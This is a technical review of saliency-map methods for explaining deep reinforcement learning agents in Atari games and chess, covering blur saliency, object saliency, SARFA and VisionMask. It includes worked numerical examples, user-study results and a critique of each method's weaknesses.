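The strongest evidence for the maps comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues knew beforehand what the maps should highlight. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, one for each action, and lit up the one for the action to which an expert agent gave the highest probability. They then trained "overfit" agents to predict the expert's moves, which these agents could do by copying the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents had the same task but random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the ball, the paddle and the rest of the screen.

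Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the overfit agents from the others by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint pixels were bright in the overfit agents' maps.

The control agents make this more convincing, because a method that only marked small, bright details would have highlighted the hint pixels for both kinds of agent. Greydanus and colleagues presented the experiment in a 2017 workshop paper partly as a controlled check that the maps reflect what the agents use, and the maps pass that check.

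This check is easy to pass, however, because the hints were small, sharply defined and far from everything else, which suits blur particularly well, and each hint revealed the whole answer. An agent that depended on something large, or on the relation between several objects, would be a harder case. Because the agents learned to imitate a policy, the experiment provides evidence about the actor's maps but not the critic's.

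### The student survey

Greydanus and colleagues then asked whether the maps help people without expertise. They showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of an overfit and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
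| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of people who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Those who switched to the correct answer generally said that the overfit agent depended on "the green dots".

The students also said what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the overfit agent, 67.7% named the ball when they had no maps, and the same share (21 students) named the hint pixels when they had them. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% without maps to 32.3% with them. Greydanus and colleagues think this is because the map showed the paddle, the ball and the bricks all at once. Only 18 students judged the control agent to be more robust, so at least three of the 21 who saw that the overfit agent relied on the hint pixels did not reach the right conclusion about robustness.

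Every student saw the videos with maps second, and no group watched the plain videos twice. Some of the improvement could therefore come from watching a second time. The task also suited the maps, because a single bright spot revealed the answer.

Later studies that tested broader understanding found that saliency maps helped less. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Only participants given both saliency maps and bars showing the types of reward the agent expected did significantly better than those given no explanation. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes another study in which saliency maps helped people no more than the same game states without them.

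### Blind spots

Blurring a uniform area leaves it unchanged, so its score is zero however the network uses it. The gradient maps of Wang and colleagues highlighted the road in Enduro for the value stream, but a blur map cannot highlight the middle of a plain stretch of road, even if the value estimate depends on that stretch being empty. The tunnel in Breakout can appear in a blur map because it is narrow enough for the blur to fill it with grey from the bricks on either side.

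This may affect the sudden start of the "tunneling mode". When a brick disappears, new edges appear within one frame, so the blur removes more there. This cannot be the full explanation, because Greydanus and colleagues report that the site stopped being salient once the tunnel was finished, even though the edges were still there.

Size matters as well as contrast. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Pong on an 80 × 80 grid with a ball of 1 × 2 pixels and paddles of 2 × 8. Against a plain background, a blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels leaves these shares of the original contrast at an object's centre:

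| Object | Size in pixels | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1 × 2 | 3% |
| Paddle | 2 × 8 | 21% |
| Solid block | 20 × 20 | More than 99% |

The blur nearly erases the ball and strongly dims the thin paddle, but it only softens the edges of the block. Even if a network depended on all three equally, the block's interior would be dark in the map. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tiny dots in a corridor lose more contrast than a ghost does, which could exaggerate the corridors' importance. The Pong result is the opposite of what this bias would produce, because the paddle lit up and the ball, which the blur removes more completely, did not.

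Squaring the change in output discards its sign. If blurring an alien lowers V by 0.3 and blurring an enemy shot raises it by 0.3, the critic's map shows both equally bright, although one is an opportunity and the other a danger. Keeping the signed difference V − V′ distinguishes them and requires no extra computation. If one mask covers both the alien and the shot, their effects can cancel before the squaring, and neither appears on the map.

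The actor's score has a problem that the critic's does not, because it adds up the changes in all the logits. Part of this is the common shift, which doesn't affect the policy at all. But the score also counts changes in actions that the agent was never likely to take. Take the earlier Breakout logits of 2 for "left", 0 for "nothing" and "button", and −1 for "right". Suppose that blurring some detail of the wall lowers "right" to −4, and that blurring the ball lowers "left" to 0:

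| Region blurred | Probability of "left" | Blur score | Score with the mean change removed | Score from the log-odds of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of the wall | 0.76 → 0.79 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 0.01 |
| Ball | 0.76 → 0.30 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

The wall gets more than twice the ball's score even though it barely affects the choice of "left". Subtracting the mean change removes the common shift but leaves the ratio of the two scores unchanged. Scoring half the squared change in the log-odds of the chosen action puts nearly all the weight on the ball. Puri and colleagues criticise blur saliency for counting every action, and Huber and colleagues found that scoring only the chosen action makes the maps depend much more on the network's output layer.

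Features learned for the critic can also affect the actor's map through the common shift, which would make the two maps more alike than the policy and the value estimate are. Greydanus and colleagues still saw differences between the maps, such as the tunnel in one and the ball and paddle in the other.

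## Removing whole objects: object saliency

Blur saliency tests locations on a fixed grid, regardless of what is there. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, instead erase one object at a time from the screen, such as a ghost or a dot, and record how much the value of the agent's move changes. Three of them had introduced the method in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which gives more detail on how they detected objects.

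### Find, erase, rerun

1. Cut out a small picture, or template, of each type of object in the game.
2. Slide each template across the screen and compute how closely it matches the pixels beneath it. Record an object wherever the match is close.
3. Run the Q-network on the unaltered screen s and note the chosen action a and its value Q(s,a).
4. Paint over one detected object o with the background colour, which gives the screen sₒ. Run the network again and record Q(sₒ,a) for the same action.
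5. Give the whole object the score w(o) = Q(s,a) − Q(sₒ,a).
6. Put the object back and repeat steps 4 and 5 for the next one.

Iyer and colleagues call an object "good" if removing it lowers the action value, which gives a positive score, and "bad" if removing it raises the action value, which gives a negative score. In Ms. Pac-Man, dots, cherries and edible ghosts should have positive scores, and dangerous ghosts should have negative ones. *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020) sets out the same expectations but subtracts in the opposite order, so all its signs are reversed. Good objects appear dark in these maps, which can also mislead readers.

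Iyer and colleagues count 2k network runs for k objects, but k + 1 are enough because the unaltered screen is the same each time. For a handful of ghosts and enemies, this is far fewer than the 256 altered frames a blur map needs. If the input is a stack of frames, the object has to be painted over in every frame, or its earlier positions remain in the input.

### Object channels

The same two papers also give the network an extra image, or channel, for each type of object, together with the ordinary screen. Each channel has a 1 at every pixel that belongs to an object of that type and a 0 elsewhere. The researchers also scaled rewards by the largest reward in the game instead of clipping them all to 1, because clipping makes a dot and a cherry worth the same.

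Agents with object channels scored higher in 18 of 20 comparisons across five games and four training algorithms. With double DQN, a variant of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate action values, the average score rose from 2,029 to 2,453 in Ms. Pac-Man but only from 29.3 to 29.6 in Freeway. A later paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), compares agents that receive various kinds of object mask with agents that receive the standard screen.

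Object saliency works on any network that outputs action values, with or without object channels. Iyer and colleagues' main example comes from a plain double DQN. If an agent does have object channels, the researcher must erase the object from its channel as well as from the screen, because otherwise the network still receives the object's exact position.

### Pixel maps and object maps of Ms. Pac-Man

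In that example, the agent moves right. The pixel map, made from the gradient of the chosen action's value, shows a vague bright region. The object map shows separate dots and ghosts in different shades of grey, and Iyer and colleagues judge by eye that it is easier to understand. But the maps differ in method as well as in unit, since the pixel map is made by taking a derivative and the object map by deleting objects. Averaging the gradient over the same object outlines would show how much of the improvement comes from using objects.

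*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the maps to compare a double DQN with and without object channels. The two agents chose the same action in 98% of 1,000 states from a game played by a person. In one state where they differed, a ghost is just to the left of Ms. Pac-Man. The agent without channels moves left, towards the ghost, and its map highlights a dot beyond the ghost but not the ghost. The agent with channels moves right, and its map highlights the ghost. In another state, Ms. Pac-Man is near the right edge of the maze, where an exit leads round to the left edge. The agent with channels takes the exit, and its map highlights dots on both sides of the screen.

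Each of these maps explains the value of the move that its agent chose. In the ghost example, one map is for "left" and the other for "right", so they differ in both the agent and the action explained. The plain agent's value for "right" might also depend on the ghost. Mapping both actions for both agents would show whether it does.

Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, compared two other agents on three frames of the same game. The better agent scored almost twice as much as the weaker one. In its object maps, dots nearby and along its path had high saliency, and everything farther away had about equal saliency. In the weaker agent's maps, distant objects also affected the action value unevenly. Sundar could draw no useful conclusion about the difference from the pixel maps.

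### What people could do with the maps

Iyer and colleagues tested object saliency maps of Ms. Pac-Man on 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh. Lewis, Li and Sycara (2020) report in *Deep Learning, Transparency and Trust in Human Robot Teamwork* that the participants were students in human factors classes, aged 20 to 29.

In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip twice, then saw three object maps and had to say whether the maps came from that clip. In half of the 20 trials they did, and in the others they came from a clip where Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second. The pooled answers of all 40 participants separated matches from mismatches better than individuals did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81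 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

This shows that people can link the maps to the game, but not that they used the scores to do it. An object map also shows where the objects are, so unshaded outlines might have worked as well.

The second task was to predict the agent's next move at a junction. Half the participants saw three ordinary screenshots and half saw the corresponding object maps:

| | Screenshots | Object maps |
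|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions over 10 trials | 56.5% | 58.0% |
| Trial 9: predicted "left", towards a cherry | 75% | – |
| Trial 9: predicted "down", the agent's actual move | – | 60% |

The overall difference was not significant, and Lewis and colleagues add that predictions made from maps were not significantly better than chance. The best example in favor of the maps is trial 9, where participants with screenshots reasoned from the rules of the game and chose the cherry, while the maps showed dark dots below. Participants with maps also did better in trial 3, and those with screenshots did better in trial 2. But none of these three results would meet the 0.005 threshold required by a strict correction for testing ten trials, since their p-values were between 0.007 and 0.027.

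Two reported p-values for the matching task don't fit their test statistics. The p-value should be about 0.004, not 0.04, for the improvement with practice, and about 0.009, not less than 0.001, for the tendency to answer "match" more often for true matches. Both results remain significant at the 5% level.

The design also limits what the second task can show. The maps left out the walls and made object types hard to distinguish, and nobody saw maps and screenshots together. The study therefore tested object maps as a substitute for the screen, although in practice people would use them alongside it. Lewis and colleagues later replaced the maps with sentences such as "The Pac-Man moves up to eat the dot above her". People in a separate online survey found the sentences more satisfying than the maps, but the 17 participants who repeated the two tasks with sentences were no more accurate.

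### Objects instead of pixels

Deleting an object gives the whole object one score and the background beside it none. The ball and the paddle get separate scores however close they are, unlike in a blur map.

Painting over objects, unlike blurring them, removes both large and small ones completely, which also makes them easier to compare. The score keeps its sign because the difference is not squared.

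The scores still depend on what the researcher counts as one object. Suppose either of two dots is enough to make a corridor attractive to the agent. Removing one dot at a time changes little, so both score near zero, but removing them together would produce a large score. Measures that add up pixel scores inside an outline don't test the object as a whole and can't reveal such joint effects either. Examples include the relevance ratio of Lapuschkin and colleagues and the object totals in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

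One of Sundar's two arguments for using objects as the unit of saliency concerns adversarial noise, a faint change to the pixels designed to alter the agent's move. In frames from Freeway and Space Invaders, the noise fell only on objects when the limit on its size was small enough. This is puzzling, because Sundar's formula changes every pixel that has a non-zero derivative by the same amount, however small the limit.

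The better argument for object saliency is a test over one whole game of Ms. Pac-Man. Sundar replaced 9 × 9 patches of the screen, starting with the pixels each map scored highest, and measured how far the softmax score of the chosen action fell. Among five methods, object saliency produced the largest fall and Grad-CAM the smallest. The test somewhat favours object saliency, which also works by erasing small areas, but the result suggests that the highlighted objects mattered to the choice.

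### Things without a template

An object saliency map can only highlight the kinds of object the researcher chose to detect. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* used a detector for six types of object in Ms. Pac-Man. Walls and score digits get no saliency value unless someone makes templates for them, and a gap in the Breakout wall has no pixels of its own to paint over. A reader could easily mistake their absence from the map for evidence that the agent ignores them.

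Detection errors have the same effect. On 100 test images from each of five games, every detection was correct, but the detector missed 4% to 12% of the objects, depending on the game. In Ms. Pac-Man it missed 8%. In the saliency map, a ghost that the detector misses looks the same as one that the agent ignores. Drawing untested areas in a separate colour would distinguish the two.

Sundar replaced the templates with a program that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This program can also pick out digits and walls, but it merges patches of fewer than five pixels into their surroundings, so it may miss the smallest objects.

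Drawing a box by hand also works for things that stay in one place. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* did this for the score display in Amidar, a maze game similar to Ms. Pac-Man, and found it often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers then changed the displayed score during play, for example by freezing it, counting it down or setting it to random numbers. The agent earned less reward under every change, which confirms that it depended on the display. But the score's object saliency stayed almost the same, so the map could not show which changes would harm play the most.

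The effect of an enemy's distance is harder to isolate with object saliency, because removing an enemy removes its position, type and presence together. Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, the correlations between distance from the player and object saliency for the five enemies were weak, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12, even though nearby enemies had seemed more salient. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were close to zero.

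Moving an object is a better test of whether a distance matters than deleting the object. Anderson and colleagues similarly changed one property at a time in their strategy game, turning a friendly tank into an enemy or a large tank into a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, the equivalent would be to replace a dangerous ghost with an edible one to test whether the network distinguishes them.

### Separating value from choice

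Iyer and colleagues present w(o) as an explanation of why the agent chose its action, but like any map of Q(s,a), it also includes the value of the state. For example, removing a ghost may raise the value of every move.

A simple correction is to subtract the mean change over all n actions:

w′(o) = [Q(s,a) − Q(sₒ,a)] − (1/n) Σ [Q(s,b) − Q(sₒ,b)], where the sum runs over all actions b.

This equals the drop in the centred advantage of the chosen action. Suppose that Ms. Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost close by on the left and some dots on the right, and that the agent moves right. With invented numbers:

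| Object removed | Left | Up | Down | Right | Drop for "right" | Mean drop | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Nearby ghost | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 | −2 | −3.75 | 1.75 |
| Distant ghost | 5 | 9 | 9 | 11 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dots on the right | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The plain score marks the nearby ghost as a "bad" object, which is correct in that the ghost lowers the value of moving right. But its corrected score is positive, because the ghost is the main reason to go right instead of left. The distant ghost lowers the values of all four actions equally, so its corrected score is zero. The mean drop across the four actions gives a separate map of the value estimate, in which both ghosts are negative and the dots are positive.

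Mixing value with choice may also have made prediction harder for participants in the human study. They had to guess a direction from maps where some of the shading could reflect how good or bad the whole situation was.

In Ms. Pac-Man, several of the agent's nine actions can have the same effect in a given corridor, so the mean counts some moves more than once. A researcher should instead average over the distinct moves available at that point in the maze.

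## Scoring only what bears on the chosen action: SARFA and learned action masks

Subtracting the mean change from an object's score removes whatever affects all actions alike, but the result still depends on what happens to actions the agent rejected. Puri and colleagues tried to solve both problems with one score, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It works with any way of altering the input. They blur patches of the screen in Atari games, as Greydanus and colleagues did, and remove pieces in chess and Go.

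### Two complaints from one chess position

SARFA grew out of an attempt to understand the chess moves of AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by reinforcement learning, as Puri, Verma and colleagues explain in *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (2020), a plain-language account of the project. Existing saliency maps missed important pieces or highlighted irrelevant ones.

Both of their complaints concern the chess position described earlier, in which White moves a bishop to b6. The first is that earlier scores mark White's queen, although it matters about equally to every move. By contrast, removing the white knight that protects the bishop on b6 makes this move fail but hardly affects the others. A score with what Puri and colleagues call specificity would mark the knight and leave out the queen.

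The second complaint is that adding up the changes over all moves can highlight pieces that matter only to moves other than the chosen one. Removing the black pawn on c6, for example, hardly changes the value of the chosen move, bishop to b6, but makes another bishop move, to b4, much better, so the summed score marks the pawn as important. Puri and colleagues want a score to ignore such pieces, a property they call relevance.

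Not all the earlier scores fail in both ways. The pawn does not affect Iyer and colleagues' object score, because the value of the chosen move stays the same, so that score fails only on the queen. For blur saliency, Puri and colleagues write the actor's score as a change in action probabilities, which stay the same when all the logits shift by the same amount. But Greydanus and colleagues used the logits themselves, and the first complaint does apply to those.

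The second complaint is also open to dispute. A player who asks why the bishop went to b6 and not to b4 would want to know about the pawn, because it makes b4 unattractive. A score that discounts the pawn measures only what supports b6 itself.

### From action values to a SARFA score

Let a* be the chosen action, s the unaltered screen and s′ the screen with one region hidden. The score takes five steps:

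1. Turn the action values into shares with a softmax: P(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.
2. Measure specificity as the drop in the chosen action's share: Δp = P(s,a*) − P(s′,a*).
3. Leave out a* and apply the softmax to the remaining actions, which gives shares R(s,b) before the change and R(s′,b) after it. Compare the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D = Σ R(s′,b) · log[R(s′,b) / R(s,b)]. D is 0 if the other actions keep their relative shares, and grows as these shares move apart.
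4. Turn D into a measure of relevance between 0 and 1: K = 1 / (1 + D).
5. Combine the two with a harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

In chess, where removing a piece can make some moves illegal, only moves that are legal on both boards count.

Suppose a simple game has three actions, "left", "stay" and "right", with values of 1, 1 and 3, so the agent moves right. A researcher hides the score display, then the ball, then a distractor that makes moving left look worse while it is on the screen. On the unaltered screen, the share of "right" is exp(3) / [exp(1) + exp(1) + exp(3)] = 20.09 / 25.52 = 0.787.

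Hiding the score display lowers all three values by 1. The shares stay the same, so Δp is 0 and the SARFA score is 0.

Hiding the ball lowers only the value of "right", from 3 to 2. Its share falls to 7.39 / 12.83 = 0.576, so Δp = 0.211. "Left" and "stay" still have equal shares of the remainder, so D = 0 and K = 1. The score is 2 · 0.211 / 1.211 = 0.348.

Hiding the distractor raises "left" from 1 to 2. The value of "right" does not change, but its share falls to 20.09 / 30.19 = 0.665, so Δp = 0.1217. With "right" excluded, the shares of the other two actions change from 0.5 each to 0.731 and 0.269. This gives D = 0.111 and K = 0.900, and the score is 2 · 0.900 · 0.1217 / (0.900 + 0.1217) = 0.214.

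Here are the results beside three simpler scores, computed from the same action values:

| Hidden | Values of left, stay, right | Half the squared change, all actions | Drop in the chosen action's value | Half the squared change in the largest value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 0, 0, 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ball | 1, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.348 |
| Distractor | 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.214 |

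The squared change over all actions, which blur saliency uses to score the actor, ranks the score display first and ranks the ball and the distractor equally. The drop in the chosen action's value, used in object saliency, ranks the score display and the ball equally, as does the change in the largest value. SARFA is the only one of the four measures that ranks the ball alone at the top. But it gives the distractor 62% of the ball's score, while two of the simpler measures give the distractor exactly zero.

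A SARFA map also can't explain the value estimate. In this example, hiding the score display lowers every action value, but SARFA leaves the display dark by design. Huber and colleagues tested several perturbation methods on Atari agents and similarly concluded that explaining the choice of action requires different methods from explaining the state value.

The researcher can reuse the altered screens to map any other action by putting it in place of a*. Puri and colleagues mapped the three best moves in one chess position this way. The maps highlighted a pawn on g7 only for the queen move that protected it.

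### How much the relevance term does

In the worked example, the distractor's score depends almost entirely on specificity. Setting K to 1 would only raise the score from 0.214 to 0.217.

This follows from the harmonic mean. When Δp is much smaller than K, the score is close to 2Δp whatever K is. The mean also compresses large drops more than small ones. The distractor's Δp is 58% of the ball's, so the full formula brings their scores closer together.

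The number of actions also limits how far K can fall. If the three other actions in Breakout start with equal shares, D cannot exceed log 3, so K cannot fall below 0.48. With 30 other legal moves in a chess position, the lower limit is 0.23. K can fall further only if hiding something promotes an action that previously had a very small share. In a game with just two actions, K is always 1 because the only other action always has the entire remaining share. The relevance term can therefore vary more in chess than in most Atari games.

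K has a visible effect in the Ms. Pac-Man example used for object saliency, where the agent moves right at a junction with a ghost close by on the left. Removing the ghost lowers the share of "right" from 0.79 to 0.48. It also makes "left", which had been far worse, as good as "up" and "down". K therefore falls to 0.52, which lowers the ghost's score to 0.39 from the 0.47 it would have with K at 1. The dots on the right score higher, at 0.50, whereas subtracting the mean change had ranked the ghost above the dots, at 1.75 to 1.25.

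The two rankings differ because the ghost is the main reason not to go left, while the dots are the main reason to prefer "right" to its closest competitors, "up" and "down". Removing the dots reduces the lead of "right" over the next-best move from 2 to 0.5, and removing the ghost reduces it to 1.

SARFA can also score a feature too low when two actions do the same thing. Suppose the three-action game has a fourth action, "right with the button pressed", and the button has no effect. Hiding the ball now lowers the values of both versions of the move from 3 to 2. The chosen version loses less of its share because its duplicate gets worse too, and SARFA counts the duplicate's fall as an effect on another action. The ball's score drops from 0.348 to 0.138, although the game is unchanged. Merging equivalent actions before the first step, by taking the larger of their values, restores the original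 score.

### Scale, negative drops and agents without action values

A softmax depends on the size of the gaps between action values, which depends on how the researcher scaled the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every true action value by ten without changing the best action. In the example, the values become 10, 10 and 30, and hiding the ball lowers "right" to 20. The softmax share of "right" then falls only from almost exactly 1 to 0.9999, so the ball's SARFA score is about 0.0002 instead of 0.348.

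Dividing each map by its largest score would make the ball bright again if it were the most salient object, but not if hiding something else would change the agent's choice. Suppose hiding the paddle lowers "right" from 3 to 0. With the original values, the paddle scores 0.77, about twice as much as the ball. With values ten times larger, it scores almost 1, roughly 5,500 times as much as the ball, and the ball disappears from the normalised map. At this scale, the map shows little except the regions whose removal would change the agent's action.

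Gaps that are too small also cause problems. Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.04 in Seaquest. If one of 18 actions leads all the others by that much, its softmax share is 0.058, and hiding everything that favours it lowers the share only to 0.056. The SARFA score is then about 0.004. A map of such small scores needs strong amplification, which also amplifies any noise.

One remedy is to choose a single number for the whole game, divide all action values by it before the softmax, and report it with the map. Another is to score the drop in the log-odds of the chosen action, which this example suggests is a good substitute. The drops are 0 for the score display, 1 for the ball and 0.62 for the distractor, almost the same proportions as SARFA gives. With values ten times larger, the ball's drop is 10 and the paddle's is 30, so the ball stays visible. However, the distractor's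 drop is then 9.3, close to the ball's, because at that scale the log-odds depend almost entirely on the chosen action's lead over the next-best action.

The formula works poorly when hiding a region raises the chosen action's share. If hiding an enemy raises "right" from 3 to 4, Δp is −0.12 and the score is −0.28, although Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1. Worse, the score can turn positive again. With Δp = −0.6 and K = 0.5, it is 6. The paper gives no rule for such cases. Setting negative drops to zero before the last step keeps the score in range but leaves out every region that lowered the chosen action's share. A separate map of the negative drops would show those regions.

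The SARFA paper also does not explain what replaces Q(s,a) for the Atari agents. SARFA's formula requires action values, but Puri and colleagues used A3C agents from Greydanus and colleagues, which output logits and a state value. Logits are the natural substitute, with the advantage that their softmax is the agent's real policy and its scale is not arbitrary. Δp is then the drop in the probability of the chosen action.

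SARFA still gives the same logit drop a lower score when the agent is more confident in its move. In the earlier Breakout example, where blurring the ball lowered the logit of "left" by 2, SARFA gives the ball a score of 0.54 if the logit started at 1, but only 0.09 if it started at 6. Anyone who compares published SARFA maps should therefore check in the code which numbers went into the softmax and how it handled negative drops.

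### What the chess experiments measured

For Atari, Puri and colleagues compare SARFA with blur saliency only by eye, on frames from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders that Greydanus and colleagues had published with their code. They judge that SARFA picks out regions more precisely and omits several that do not bear on the action. But a map with fewer bright regions looks more precise whether or not it is correct. The softmax alone can produce such a map, since it suppresses every region that does not come close to changing a confident agent's move.

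The numbers come from chess, and from Stockfish, which searches through possible moves and rates positions with hand-made rules. Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 players of intermediate to strong club level, with ratings from 1600 to 2000. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with one of three maps:

| | No map | SARFA | Blur saliency's score | Object saliency's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
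| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time in seconds | 77.53 | 67.02 | 70.95 | 102.26 |

Testing people on puzzles is a better user study than asking whether they like a map, because a puzzle has a right answer. Players given either of the rival maps did worse than players given none, which shows that a bad map can do harm. Puri and colleagues found that the blur-type maps often confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic.

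The write-up is careless, however. The text describes the object maps as slightly better than no map, but in the table, players who had them solved less than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took 25 seconds longer. According to the introduction, SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and cuts time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but neither figure follows from the table. The paper also reports no margins of error. If the 600 answers were spread evenly, each percentage rests on about 150 of them. SARFA's lead of almost 16 points over no map, which does not depend on the doubtful object-map column, is then unlikely to be chance.

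Even so, the study measured how well a map works as a hint. Stockfish's move was the solution to the puzzle, so a map of the pieces that support it reveals part of the solution. A map could be a good hint and still misrepresent what Stockfish's evaluation depends on.

*Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020) describes the second test as a comparison between the maps and what experts pay attention to. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move, and a majority vote decided which pieces counted. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, better than both rivals. The agreement is impressive, but this test has the same limit as the first, because a program may rate a move highly for reasons that experts do not share.

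Puri and colleagues also found that the full formula beat Δp alone, K alone, and the average, geometric mean and minimum of the two on these puzzles. So the relevance term does help to match experts in chess, where there are many alternative moves.

In a robustness check, they removed from each position one piece that the experts had left unmarked and, separately, one that SARFA had scored as unimportant. The area stayed at 0.92 both times. Individual maps may still have changed, but the result suggests that irrelevant pieces rarely disrupt the ranking.

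Puri and colleagues acknowledge three further limits. SARFA can't mark an empty square or file, even an important one, because there is nothing to remove. Some altered states are impossible in the game, such as Pong without a paddle. The method also scores each feature alone, so two pieces that can stand in for each other may both get low scores.

### A test of the relevance term on Atari agents

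An experiment by another group comes close to isolating what K adds in Atari games. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's move from its saliency scores. For each object on the screen, they found the action for which the object scored highest. A dot west of Pac-Man, for example, should score highest for going west. They then took a vote among the objects within a certain distance of the player and counted how often the winning action was the one the agent took.

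One study compared SARFA with three gradient methods and with plain occlusion, which replaces one feature and records the drop in the output. It used 7,419 frames from a simplified Pac-Man and 6,000 frames each from Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout. Plain occlusion gave the best predictions in most cases. In one Pac-Man example, occlusion and SARFA assigned the nearby dots to the same sensible moves, while the gradient methods linked some dots to moves that could not reach them.

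Chen and colleagues computed occlusion from the output after the softmax, so their occlusion score is Δp, the specificity term in SARFA. Comparing this score with the full SARFA formula therefore shows the effect of adding the relevance term, which in most cases did not improve the predictions. Scores computed after the softmax consistently did better than scores computed before it, which supports Puri and colleagues' first complaint more than their second.

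The researchers chose the test's distance measure separately for each game, and its vote among objects is a crude model of how a network combines them. A score could therefore reflect the network accurately and still do badly on the test. SARFA has done better on other measures, and Saulières mentions a metric on which it was one of the two best methods.

### VisionMask: a network that produces one mask per action

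SARFA hides one region at a time and applies a fixed formula. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead trained a second network to produce the map directly, as a mask that keeps as little of the screen as possible while the agent still behaves as before. This gives one mask per state, which shows what is enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour but does not contrast the chosen action with others.

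VisionMask produces a separate mask for each action. Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), built it from an image-segmentation network called DeepLabv3. For a screen s and n possible actions, it outputs n masks, each with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Mask mᵢ then produces a partly hidden screen

sᵢ = mᵢ · s + (1 − mᵢ) · r,

where r is a replacement picture, usually the game's plain background. The agent itself stays fixed, and training adjusts only the explainer. With a for the action the agent chose on the full screen and z(a|sᵢ) for the logit of a on a masked screen, the training objective has four parts:

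- The agent should still choose a when it sees only what mₐ keeps. The loss is −log π(a|sₐ).
- The logit of a should be higher on its own masked screen than on those of the other actions. The loss is −log[exp(z(a|sₐ)) / Σ exp(z(a|sᵢ))], summed over all masks i.
- Whatever a mask leaves out should be useless for choosing. The explainer also shows the agent the opposite of each mask and pays a penalty if the resulting action probabilities are far from equal.
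- Masks should be small. The loss is the distance between a mask's average value and a target, with 0.1 working best in tests on Super Mario Bros.

The third part helps where hiding one region at a time fails because another region gives the same information. In Pong, for example, the ball and the opponent's paddle both show the ball's height. VisionMask has to cover both, because if the opposite mask left either one visible, it would still help the agent choose its action.

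An equal change in all logits does not affect the first part of the loss, because it cancels in the softmax over actions on one screen. It does affect the second part, which compares one action's logit across different screens. If showing the score display raises every logit by 5, the explainer can lower the second part by including the display in the mask for a and leaving it out of the masks for other actions, even though the display does not affect the choice. Using log-probabilities instead of logits in the second part would remove this incentive.

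### Results in six environments

Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the 3D shooter VizDoom and a highway-driving simulation. They compared it with blur saliency, SARFA and three methods for image classifiers. LIME fits a linear model to the effect of hiding patches of similar pixels, and RISE tries many random masks. Explainer, by Stalder and colleagues (2022), trains a network much as VisionMask does, but without a separate contrast for each action.

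One of their measures, accuracy, is the share of frames on which the agent chooses the same action after the map has dimmed the screen in proportion to its scores. Another, deletion, removes pixels from the most salient onwards and averages the probability of the chosen action along the way, so lower is better. In percent, the results for the Atari games were:

| Method | Enduro: accuracy | Enduro: deletion | Seaquest: accuracy | Seaquest: deletion | Ms. Pac-Man: accuracy | Ms. Pac-Man: deletion |
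|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 88.1 | 36.3 | 90.1 | 14.3 | 84.5 | 32.7 |
| RISE | 90.3 | 37.6 | 92.0 | 8.1 | 92.6 | 26.2 |
| Blur saliency | 27.4 | 34.6 | 44.6 | 14.4 | 46.1 | 39.1 |
| SARFA | 27.9 | 33.3 | 44.8 | 7.6 | 42.4 | 18.8 |
| Explainer | 90.2 | 34.2 | 95.3 | 13.4 | 97.6 | 19.6 |
| VisionMask | 98.7 | 32.9 | 99.6 | 6.4 | 98.7 | 17.0 |

VisionMask scored best on both measures in all three games. It also scored best on an insertion test, which uncovers the most salient pixels first. Across all six environments, its only loss on these three measures was to RISE, on deletion in Super Mario Bros.

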